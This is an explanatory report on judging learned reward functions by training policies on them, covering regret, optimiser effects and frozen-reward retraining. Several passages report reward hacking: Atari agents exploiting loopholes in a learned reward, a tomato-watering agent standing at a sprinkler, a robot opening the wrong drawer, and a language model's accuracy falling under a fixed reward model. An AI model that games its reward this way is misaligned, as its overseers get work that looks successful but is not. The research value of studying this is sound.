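# Judging a learned reward by the policy trained on it, and what the result says about other environments

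## Learned rewards, policies and environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximize the total reward. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. A designer can base the reward function for an arcade game on the game's score, but for most other tasks nobody knows how to write one down. Researchers have therefore worked since at least 2000 on learning reward functions from people, using demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two attempts at it, or ratings. A function learned this way is called a learned reward. The usual way to check whether it is any good is to train an agent on it and watch how the agent behaves, which is known as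 the rollout method.

### A task whose reward nobody can write down

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed some of what a driver balances on a highway: a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. A reward function has to give each of these an exact weight. Both men could drive, but neither believed he could state the weights with confidence. They conceded that the goal is easy to describe in English (a driver is perhaps maximising "personal happiness"), but a learning algorithm must be given it as a function of the situations the car can be in.

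Experts who write a driving reward anyway tend to get it wrong. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published rewards for self-driving cars and found nine with enough detail for a simple test. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher total. The remaining two got this comparison right but were still far too lenient about risk. Even the most cautious of the nine would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by the authors' rough estimate of that group's record. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

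Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a car on it, watched it drive, adjusted the weights, and repeated the process until the driving looked right. Knox and colleagues worry that this fits the reward to the one setting the designer is watching, with unknown effects in other settings. The same worry applies to learned rewards.

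Asking a language model to write the reward does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 write rewards for three simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a diabetes patient, and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. In one condition, Gemini was given a very detailed description of the goal, which another language model had written after reading the code of the correct reward. The resulting rewards still often ranked behaviour quite differently from the correct reward. Gemini succeeded with simpler goals, such as raising the average speed of traffic, but had more trouble with goals that involved trade-offs.

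### Environment, policy, return and regret

An *environment* consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities of the different starting states, and the *dynamics*, which give the probability of each next state after an action in a state. For a car, the dynamics include how other drivers react and how well the brakes grip on a wet road. Textbooks usually combine the environment and the reward in a "Markov decision process", but this report separates them because one reward can be used in many environments. The separation also reflects what people know in practice. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone learning a reward typically knows the possible states and actions exactly, but finds out about the starting states and the dynamics only by interacting with the environment.

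A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may choose at random with fixed probabilities. A *rollout*, which many authors call a trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions that results from running a policy once in an environment from a starting state.

The *return* of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ at step t and lands in state sₜ₊₁, then under a reward function R

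return = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where γ, the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. With γ = 0.9 each step of delay costs a tenth of its value. Chance plays a part in most environments, so the same policy produces different rollouts with different returns, and what matters is the average over all of them, the expected return G(π) of the policy π. Nobody can observe G(π) directly, but the mean return over a number of rollouts is an unbiased estimate of it.

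*Regret* measures how far a policy falls short. Write π* for the best policy in the environment, the one with the highest expected return. Then

regret of π = G(π*) − G(π)

Both returns must use the *ground-truth reward*, which expresses what people really want. A policy with zero regret does as well as any policy could in that environment.

Suppose a car at a junction can either pull out now or wait one step. In this invented example, getting across is worth 10, a crash is worth −50, and γ is 0.9. If the car pulls out now, it gets across with probability 0.95 and crashes with probability 0.05. If it waits, the road clears and it gets across for certain.

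- Pulling out has an expected return of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7.
- Waiting brings 0 now and 10 one step later, a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Waiting is the best policy, and the regret of pulling out is 9 − 7 = 2.

Suppose the car trains on a learned reward that is correct except that it scores the crash at −5. Under this reward, pulling out appears to be worth 9.25 and waiting 9, so the trained car pulls out, and its true regret is 2. If the learned reward scores the crash at −20 instead, pulling out appears to be worth 8.5. The car then waits and its regret is zero, although the learned reward still scores a crash as less than half as bad as it is.

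### Two ways of learning a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations of an expert's behaviour to infer a reward that would explain it, reversing the usual process of learning behaviour from a reward. Ng and Russell (2000) set out this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Abbeel and Ng's method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features (in driving, for example, whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane) and that only the weights are unknown. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats. It stops when no choice of weights puts the expert ahead by more than a small amount ε. Whatever the expert's true weights are, at least one policy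 on the list then comes within ε of the expert's return. This guarantee applies only to the policy. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward, since many rewards fit the same behaviour.

Abbeel and Ng argue that simply copying the expert's actions would fail on a highway, because the traffic differs every time. They also appeal to a founding assumption of the field, that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transferability matters because a policy for one road may be useless on another, and a correct reward could be used to train a new policy for each. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the method in the same two steps, first recovering a reward and then training a policy on it.

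Learning from comparisons suits tasks that people can recognise but not perform, such as moving a robot with many joints and an unhuman body. In the version that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person watches two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A neural network r̂ (the learned reward) scores every step, and the total over a clip predicts the person's choice through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into choice probabilities:

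P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)]

If two clips have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Elo chess ratings similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the policy trains on the current r̂, and its new behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because they found that people were far more consistent when comparing.

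The formula is a convenient assumption about people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use it in some of their experiments but note that it can be limiting. For labels from a language model, they instead assume that the labeller always picks the clip with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues had earlier adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

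Rewards can also be learned from videos labeled by stage. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark where each stage of T-shirt folding begins and ends, then trained a model to score progress from 0 to 1. They used stages because, if progress were measured by elapsed time, an identical flattened shirt could count as anything from 20% to 80% done. They then used the scores to weight each piece of a demonstration when training a robot to imitate it. The robot folded an initially flat shirt in 83% of attempts and a crumpled one in 67%, compared with 8% and 0% for plain imitation.

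### Ground truth in benchmarks and elsewhere

Researchers typically test reward learning on benchmarks, standard tasks that come with a known reward. They hide that reward from the learner, let it learn from demonstrations or comparisons, and then use the hidden reward to measure the trained policy's ground-truth return. Christiano and colleagues did this with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent made substantial progress on most of them and beat ordinary reinforcement learning on Enduro, a driving game, but it never got past the first level of Qbert.

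Researchers often also use the hidden reward to label comparisons in place of people. In many of Christiano and colleagues' runs, a program answered each comparison by checking which clip earned more true reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, drew all their labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, using the true reward. Drawing labels this way avoids the expense of human labellers and is easy to repeat, but it also guarantees that the learner's assumption about its labellers is exactly right, which it may not be with real people.

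Benchmarks can also make a learned reward look better than it is. Many end a run when the agent falls over or dies, so an agent that merely stays alive collects a good deal of true reward. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) cites an agent trained on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that reached about a third of an expert's score even though its reward was the same constant at every step and so contained no information about the task. Christiano and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They removed these early endings from their tasks and instead put a penalty in the hidden reward, which the agent had to learn about like everything else.

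Outside benchmarks, there is usually no hidden ground-truth reward with which to evaluate the agent. If somebody could write one down for driving, nobody would need to learn it. People therefore have to judge the agent by watching what it does. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour, and their evidence that it worked is a video of the backflips. Shah and colleagues built a competition around human judgment. Entrants trained agents in the video game Minecraft on tasks defined only by short English descriptions, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. Human raters were to watch two agents at a time and say which had done better, and a rating system would convert their answers into scores. Shah and colleagues accepted that raters can disagree or overlook things, but saw no alternative for tasks that resist formal definition.

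In both settings, the learned reward is judged only indirectly, by totalling the hidden reward its policy earned or by having raters watch what the policy did. Knox and colleagues looked for a rigorous way to tell how well a reward matches what people want and found none in the literature. They report anecdotally that designers mostly train policies and judge them by eye. But the car at the junction waits whether its reward scores a crash at −50 or at −20, and its rollouts are identical in the two cases, so its behaviour can't show which of the two rewards it was trained on.

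## The rollout method and what its result measures

By the time Gleave and colleagues gave the rollout method its name in 2020, researchers had been using it for two decades. They needed it because a learned reward is often a neural network too complicated to check by reading it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the learned reward, so that it no longer changes.
2. Train a policy on it in some environment. The reinforcement learning algorithm that does this, together with its settings and training budget, is the *optimiser*. It sees only the learned reward.
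3. Run the trained policy many times.
4. Judge the rollouts.

In one experiment, Gleave and colleagues used a maze in which a simulated object has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned a reward from comparisons, froze it, and trained a policy on it for a million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm). Because training results vary by chance, they repeated the training nine times. The policies averaged a ground-truth return of −5.57, where closer to zero is better. Policies trained on the true reward averaged −5.19, so by this test the learned reward was nearly as good as the true one.

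Gleave and colleagues find the rollout method in use as early as 2000, when Ng and Russell tested their techniques on simple problems in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as the typical way to compare rewards, and *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the standard.

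The judgment in step 4 can come from the hidden ground-truth reward, a success rate (as with Chen and colleagues' folded T-shirts) or a person watching the rollouts. These can give different results. In a door-and-key puzzle that Wang and colleagues use, the true reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). An agent that reaches the goal in a tenth of the allowed steps gets 0.91, and one that takes nine-tenths gets 0.19, but a success rate counts both as successes.

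### Four things that determine the score

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave an early formal account of what makes a reward good, in evolutionary terms. An agent learns in an environment using some reward, and a fitness function assigns a number to the history of everything the agent does. The best reward is the one with the highest expected fitness over the environments of interest, and it can differ between agents.

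The score in the rollout method has the same structure:

score = J(O(R̂, E), E)

Here R̂ is the learned reward, E the environment, O the optimiser and J the judge. O(R̂, E) is the policy the optimiser produces from the reward in that environment. The score is usually reported as a fact about R̂, but changing E, O or J can also change the score.

The choice of optimiser can matter a great deal. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this with hand-written rewards, which an optimiser uses in the same way as learned ones. Its small grid world, adapted from Singh and colleagues, has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and true success is measured by the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Each reward is a set of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

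One of these rewards scored 232,055 over a million steps of training with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues chose this case because the gap was so large, and it narrowed when they ran the test 30 more times. The midpoints of the ranges they report for those runs are about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, still a ninefold difference.

They also ranked 107 rewards by score under four algorithms and compared the rankings, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. PPO and A2C agreed slightly, at 0.25. The other five pairs of algorithms came out between −0.08 and 0.13, so knowing which rewards did well with one algorithm said almost nothing about which would do well with the other. Changing a single setting had a similar effect. With 5,196 rewards and one algorithm, lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.8 left a correlation of only 0.07. (The discount also affects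 which policy is best, so not all of this is down to how well the algorithm learns.)

People who choose a reward by its score may discard one that would do better under a different training setup. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to pick a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid world. They then retested every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

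The same study shows the effect of the environment separately from the effect of the optimiser. The grid world is small enough for value iteration, which calculates a near-best policy from the known dynamics instead of learning one by trial and error. Booth and colleagues used it to find which behaviour earns the most under each submitted reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty. In the opposite-corner layout, the best policy under that reward is to stay by the water and never eat.

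Researchers who use ground-truth return still have to decide when to measure it. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) shows a learning curve on which the agent's performance gets worse as training goes on. If the aim is to find a good policy for a simulator, the researcher can save the best policy from training, and the result is similar to that of many leading algorithms. But if the agent has to learn while deployed, its performance at every step matters, and the same run is a failure. Booth and colleagues sum return over all of training, so slow learning lowers their scores, as does bad final behaviour.

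### Splitting the regret

Suppose the judge is ground-truth return and the environment is fixed. The regret of the trained policy then has two sources, the reward and the optimiser. Write π* for the best policy under the ground-truth reward, π̂* for the best policy under the learned reward, and π̂ for the policy that the optimiser actually produced. With G standing for ground-truth return as before,

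G(π*) − G(π̂) = [G(π*) − G(π̂*)] + [G(π̂*) − G(π̂)]

The first bracket is the *reward loss*, the regret that would remain if the optimiser did its job perfectly. It can't be negative, because no policy earns more true return than π*. The second bracket is the *optimiser loss*, the further change that comes from imperfect training. (If several policies tie for best under the learned reward, the split depends on which of them counts as π̂*, but the total does not.)

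The optimiser loss can be negative, because when the learned reward is wrong, a policy that falls short of maximising it may have a higher true return. In the junction example, the learned reward scores a crash at −5. The best policy under that reward is to pull out, which has a true return of 7, while waiting has a true return of 9, so the reward loss is 2. If training ends early and the car still waits half the time, its true return is 8. The optimiser loss is then 7 − 8 = −1, and the regret is 1. If training failed and the car always waited, the regret would be zero and would not reveal the error in the learned reward.

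A bad reward can score well if the optimiser is too weak to exploit its flaws. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for their maze that matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely gets there, but policies trained on this reward with PPO averaged −30.4, against −5.19 for the true reward, presumably because they learned to head for the wrong spot. The reward could have scored well with an optimiser that never found that spot.

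Wang and colleagues suggest that a flawed reward can also look strong because of reward hacking, in which the agent exploits an error in the reward to collect a high return. This would mislead a judge who looks at the learned reward's own total, or whose judgment has the same errors as the reward. A judge using ground-truth return would see the policy's poor performance.

### False negatives and the control run

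Gleave and colleagues use the term *false negative* for a reward that matches what people want but gets a bad result because the optimiser fails to exploit it. Wang and colleagues list fragile algorithms, badly chosen settings and chance during training as some of the causes. Gleave and colleagues also describe false positives, where a wrong reward gets a good result.

The clearest example is a ground-truth reward that does poorly when judged by the policy trained on it. In Singh and colleagues' version of the grid world, fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, so the obvious reward is a positive number for those steps and zero for all others. Of the 3,240 rewards they tried, the best one of this form did very poorly, and many others did better. They guess that it did poorly because it had no negative values. The agent's initial value estimates are roughly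 zero for every action, so a small penalty makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, which pushes it to explore. The best reward they found penalised hunger, and penalised it more when the agent was also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness.

Researchers usually guard against false negatives by training a control policy on the ground-truth reward with the same optimiser. If the control also does badly, the optimiser may be the cause. Christiano and colleagues used this comparison and aimed to do nearly as well as the control.

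Suppose, in an invented example, that the best possible return in some environment is 100. The control earns 80 and the policy trained on the learned reward earns 75. The regret of 25 looks bad by itself, but the control shows that this optimiser loses 20 even with the correct reward. It is tempting to conclude that errors in the learned reward account for the other 5. The numbers don't establish that, because the optimiser may lose more or less with the learned reward than with the true one. All of these cases fit the same result:

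| Learned reward | Return of its best policy | Reward loss | Optimiser loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but harder to learn from | 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Slightly wrong | 94 | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Badly wrong, and poorly optimised | 40 | 60 | −35 | 25 |

In the last case, which is the dangerous one, a better optimiser would raise the control's score towards 100 and lower the learned reward's score towards 40. Repeating the test with a larger training budget can therefore be informative, since it may separate the two scores.

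Policies trained on a learned reward can also score higher than the control. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze, policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons averaged −5.04, and policies trained on the true reward averaged −6.59. The true reward has no reward loss by definition, so the difference must come from a smaller optimiser loss with the learned reward, or from chance over nine runs. Christiano and colleagues also saw better results with learned rewards on some tasks. They suggest that human feedback may produce a better-shaped reward, one that gives the optimiser more guidance along the way.

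How hard the control is to beat also depends on the optimiser. The true measure of success, used directly as the reward, was the best of 107 rewards with both PPO and A2C in Booth and colleagues' tests, but it was a poor choice in Singh and colleagues' experiments, which used a simpler algorithm. Researchers can run the control only on benchmarks.

### Whether to judge a reward this way

The best argument for the rollout method is that a reward exists to produce behaviour, and this method tests the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only the policy, and someone who wants just that policy, in that environment, has little reason to care whether the reward is correct. The method also tests whether an available algorithm can learn from the reward, which matters in practice and which direct inspection of the reward would miss. As the maze with the distant spot shows, an optimiser searches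 for places where the reward is too high, which a random sample of situations may not include.

But the method is slow. Gleave and colleagues timed it on a simple task, moving an object along a line to a target. Training one policy took 16 minutes and 23 seconds, and they estimated that testing five rewards with three training runs each took over four hours. A rough version of their own method, which compares rewards directly, took 17 seconds, although the full-precision version took almost two hours. Booth and colleagues' agents each took between 3 and 11 minutes to train with the more advanced algorithms. Ten runs for each of their 5,196 rewards would have taken between 108 and 397 days per algorithm if run one at a time on a single machine, which is why they cut the list to 107. Wang and colleagues consider the resources required prohibitive for large language models.

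Running the policy can also be dangerous. Wulfe and colleagues note that trying out experimental policies is often unacceptable in driving or healthcare. Researchers can estimate a policy's return from existing data instead, but they are still judging the reward through a policy, so a bad result could come from either the reward or the training.

Wulfe et al. and Wang et al. both object mainly that the result doesn't separate problems with the reward from problems with the training. This matters most to people who develop methods for learning rewards. If a new method gets a low score, they can't tell from the score alone whether to work on the reward or on the optimiser.

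Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered the method for their pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks but decided against it. Training any policy on these tasks takes a lot of computation, and finding the best one is infeasible (a single run of the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps). They also object that a trained policy shows only which behaviour a reward ranks highest, and they wanted to know how it ranks everything else. They compared rankings of 500 rollouts instead. They still had to train policies on the ground-truth rewards to collect these rollouts, but not a new policy for every reward they evaluated. They say they wanted rewards that match what people want, not rewards that can train policies. Anyone who plans to use such a reward will still have to test whether an optimiser can learn from it.

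## Policies trained alongside the reward and policies trained afresh

Many papers that judge a learned reward by its policy skip the first step of the procedure, which is to freeze the reward. Instead, they learn the reward and the policy together and report how well that policy does. For example, Christiano and colleagues report the returns of the same policy that produced the clips people compared while the reward was still being learned.

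The alternative is to freeze the finished reward and train a new policy on it from scratch, as Gleave and colleagues did in their maze. McKinney and colleagues call the policy trained alongside the reward the "sampler", because its behaviour supplies the clips, and the new one the "relearner". They found that earlier work had mostly looked at the sampler.

Both tests measure a policy's ground-truth return, but only training a new policy from scratch tests the finished reward by itself. The policy trained alongside the reward learned from a series of rewards, each a correction of the one before, and it started every round with the skills it already had. The earlier rewards may have contributed as much to its success as the final one.

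Adversarial imitation, a family of methods that learn from demonstrations, is an extreme case. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy gets a high reward when its behaviour looks like the expert's. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator has no difference left to detect. According to *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022), the discriminator at that point can't be used as a reward to train a policy from scratch. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) likewise warns that a new agent isn't guaranteed to train properly on the final reward. However, McKinney and colleagues cite one method of learning from demonstrations whose retrained policies matched the expert.

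### How the first test can succeed and the second fail

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. The left path leads to a place that is truly worth 10, and the right path leads to a place worth nothing. Early in training the agent happens to go left, people like the clips, and the learned reward for the left-hand place settles at about 10. No clip shows the right-hand place, so the data don't determine its score, and the network happens to give it 12. The first policy keeps going left and has zero regret.

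A new policy trains on the same reward in the same environment. It begins by moving at random, finds the right-hand place, and learns to go there for the score of 12. Its true return is zero. People had corrected the reward only where the first policy went. If that policy had gone right a few times, they would have seen the clips, and their next round of comparisons would have lowered the score.

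A new policy can also fail without finding anything that the reward scores too high. It starts out clumsy and improves only if the reward gives slightly less clumsy behaviour a higher score. If most of the comparisons were between competent clips, the reward may be accurate for competent behaviour but useless for a new policy, which then never becomes competent. This failure is an optimiser loss, in the terms described earlier, while the fork produces a reward loss because the best policy under the learned reward is wrong.

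Attempts to save human effort may make both problems worse. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that people waste feedback when they compare behaviour that the current policy rarely produces. It recommends learning the reward accurately in the states the current policy visits, rather than poorly in all states. This should help the policy being trained, but it leaves the reward less tested in states that a new policy might visit.

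How accurate a reward looks also depends on the behaviour used to check it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared a reward learned from comparisons containing labelling errors with one learned from correct labels. The reward learned from labels with errors was closer to the ground truth than the other on the kind of behaviour both had been learned from, but further from it on the behaviour that occurred when policies were trained.

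### Frozen rewards in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran both tests on nine games. They extended Christiano and colleagues' method by having the agent first imitate an expert's play. They then trained the agent for 50 million steps while learning the reward from up to 6,800 comparisons, which covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons using the true game score, so they contained no human error.

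For the second test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward from the beginning, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside the reward, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the agents found loopholes in the learned reward, so the total learned reward went up during training while the game score collapsed.

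A more direct check had given little warning of this. Ibarz and colleagues had plotted the learned reward against the true reward on rollouts from successful runs. With the program's labels, the two generally agreed well, especially when added up over 1,000 steps. But the rollouts came from policies trained alongside the reward, so they mostly showed behaviour on which the reward had already been corrected. The match was also rougher over stretches of 25 steps. Ibarz and colleagues think this made some of the rewards exploitable, because an agent can take advantage of a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. It might, for example, repeatedly collect points for nearly reaching an object without picking it up.

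The original agents had less opportunity to exploit such errors for long. When an agent discovers a loophole during joint training, the behaviour soon shows up in the clips, the annotator marks it down, and the next version of the reward scores it lower. Ibarz and colleagues did see the game score drop temporarily while the learned reward rose, particularly when the labels contained mistakes. They saw persistent exploitation only after they stopped the feedback, and concluded that keeping a human in the loop was an effective protection in these games. (*Cooper* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a language model, whose accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 58% to below 52% with a fixed reward model but kept improving with one updated during training.)

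The experiment takes up half a page of the paper and used one frozen reward per game, so it gives little evidence of how common the problem is. The three failures were also in the games that Ibarz and colleagues had added because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none and are of little use for training the reward. But the frozen rewards came from the best runs, so a bad choice of run can't explain the failures.

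### Better first policies, worse retrained ones

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes retraining fail. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large control forces. They labelled 2,000 comparisons per run, spread over 50 rounds, and varied only how long the policy trained between rounds. The total training budget ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round.

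For each budget they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new policies on each, for a total of 50 retrained policies per budget. They trained the new policies with the same algorithm and settings as the original ones.

With a larger budget, the original policies got better and the retrained policies got worse. Someone who chose the budget based on how well the original policies performed would therefore have picked 8 million steps, which produced the worst rewards for training a new policy.

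McKinney and colleagues examined the clips for an explanation. In a run with the 8-million-step budget, most clips showed behaviour with a high true reward, because the policy was already good by the time most comparisons were made. With the 1-million-step budget, the clips were spread more evenly from bad to good. The researchers suggest that the high-budget reward overfitted to good behaviour and was a poor training signal for a policy starting from random movements.

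This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. One test would be to add clips of poor behaviour to the high-budget data and see whether the retrained policies improve.

### One reward network or five

McKinney and colleagues' second experiment shows the other kind of failure, in which a new policy goes to a place the original policy rarely visited. The environment is a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns true reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so few clips showed the outside room, and the reward network could give the squares in that room almost any score.

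Here McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-best policy directly from the learned reward instead of retraining by trial and error. This largely rules out a weak optimiser as the cause of a bad result.

When a single network supplied the reward, some retrained policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. The cause was "reward delusions", McKinney and colleagues' term for high scores in places the data barely cover. A delusion outside the room does harm when its score exceeds every score the agent can get inside, because the best policy under the learned reward is then to leave.

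They then repeated the experiment with the average of five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons. Every retrained policy did at least as well as its original. The networks tend to give similar scores where they have data and different scores where they have none, so averaging reduces the delusions. Suppose the inside squares score 10 and one network gives an outside square 15, while the other four give it 4. The outside square's average is 6.2, which is less than 10, so the agent has no reason to leave.

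Using five networks instead of one made almost no difference to the original policies, so a researcher who looked only at them would have concluded that the extra networks wasted computation. Christiano and colleagues had averaged several networks, but Ibarz and colleagues used only one. Given McKinney and colleagues' result, averaging might have helped in the three Atari games, but none of these studies tried it there.

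### A grid where extra training did no harm

The budget effect from HalfCheetah did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid that McKinney and colleagues also used, where the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching another. Retrained policies improved at first as the original policy's budget grew, then levelled off, and more training didn't make them significantly worse. They did slightly better than the original policies.

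The learned rewards did get worse by another measure. Their distance from the true reward, calculated without training a policy, started to grow after 400,000 steps. The retrained policies did not reflect this growth.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that gradual decline is unlikely in such a small grid. Either the original policy finds the best behaviour under the learned reward in every round, so a new policy does equally well, or it explores too little and reward learning fails completely. The retraining method may also matter because, as in the two-room grid, they calculated the new policy from the learned reward, so it never had to start from clumsy behaviour and improve. If the problem in HalfCheetah was that the learned reward guided untrained policies poorly, one would not expect to see it here.

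They are cautious about applying any of this to larger problems. HalfCheetah's true reward is a very simple function, and they don't know whether the failures in Atari have the same cause. They also say that averaging networks and training the first policy less may not help at a larger scale.

### Training for longer

A more recent experiment gave better results, with some limits. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round they train a policy on the corrected reward and compare its rollouts with those of a fixed reference policy. A program that uses the true reward labels these comparisons, and the labelled comparisons determine the next correction.

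Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies on the finished rewards for the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. After the same amount of training used during the repair, the new policies were near-optimal in all three tasks. With more training, the pandemic policies improved, the traffic policies held steady or improved, and the insulin policies eventually got worse.

The insulin reward had therefore passed the second test with less training and failed it with more, in the same environment. During the repair, each insulin policy had trained for about 1.5 million steps. The later decline probably occurred because no policy had trained long enough to discover the remaining errors, so no comparison could correct them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it means there is a limit to how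 hard anyone should optimise the reward.

In HalfCheetah, by contrast, less training of the first policy gave a better reward. The data may have had different gaps in the two cases. McKinney and colleagues' high-budget runs had too few clips of poor behaviour, whereas the insulin comparisons probably lacked behaviour that appears only after long training. The repair method also restarts its policy in every round and always includes the reference policy in the comparisons. This probably helps the reward stay accurate for less skilled behaviour, and may partly explain why the new policies did so well at first.

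Hand-written rewards can go wrong in the same way. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, describes an Atari task in which a flawed reward and the true reward rose together at first, but the true reward fell with more training. A researcher who stopped training early would have judged the flawed reward to be a good one.

### Starting from a different policy

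Retraining doesn't always start from random weights. For the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues began each round of the repair with a copy of the reference policy. They used random weights instead for a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. The flawed reward in that task also rewards the agent for standing at a sprinkler, from where dry tomatoes look watered. With the same environment and flawed reward, the agent exploited this error when it started from random weights, but not when it started from the reference policy, which had learned to water a few tomatoes.

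In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why the starting policy matters. They studied a robot arm told to open the middle drawer. The initial policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and wrongly opened the upper drawer in 14.1%. Further training on Robometer, a frozen reward model that scores camera images of the robot against the instruction, raised success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

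Their explanation assumes that training keeps the new policy close to the initial one, with a penalty for moving away. The ideal result of such training is

new probability of a rollout ∝ its initial probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the learned reward for the rollout and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all the initial policy's rollouts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all rollouts together 0.32. Both outcomes were well above average, so both became more common, even though the correct drawer scored slightly higher.

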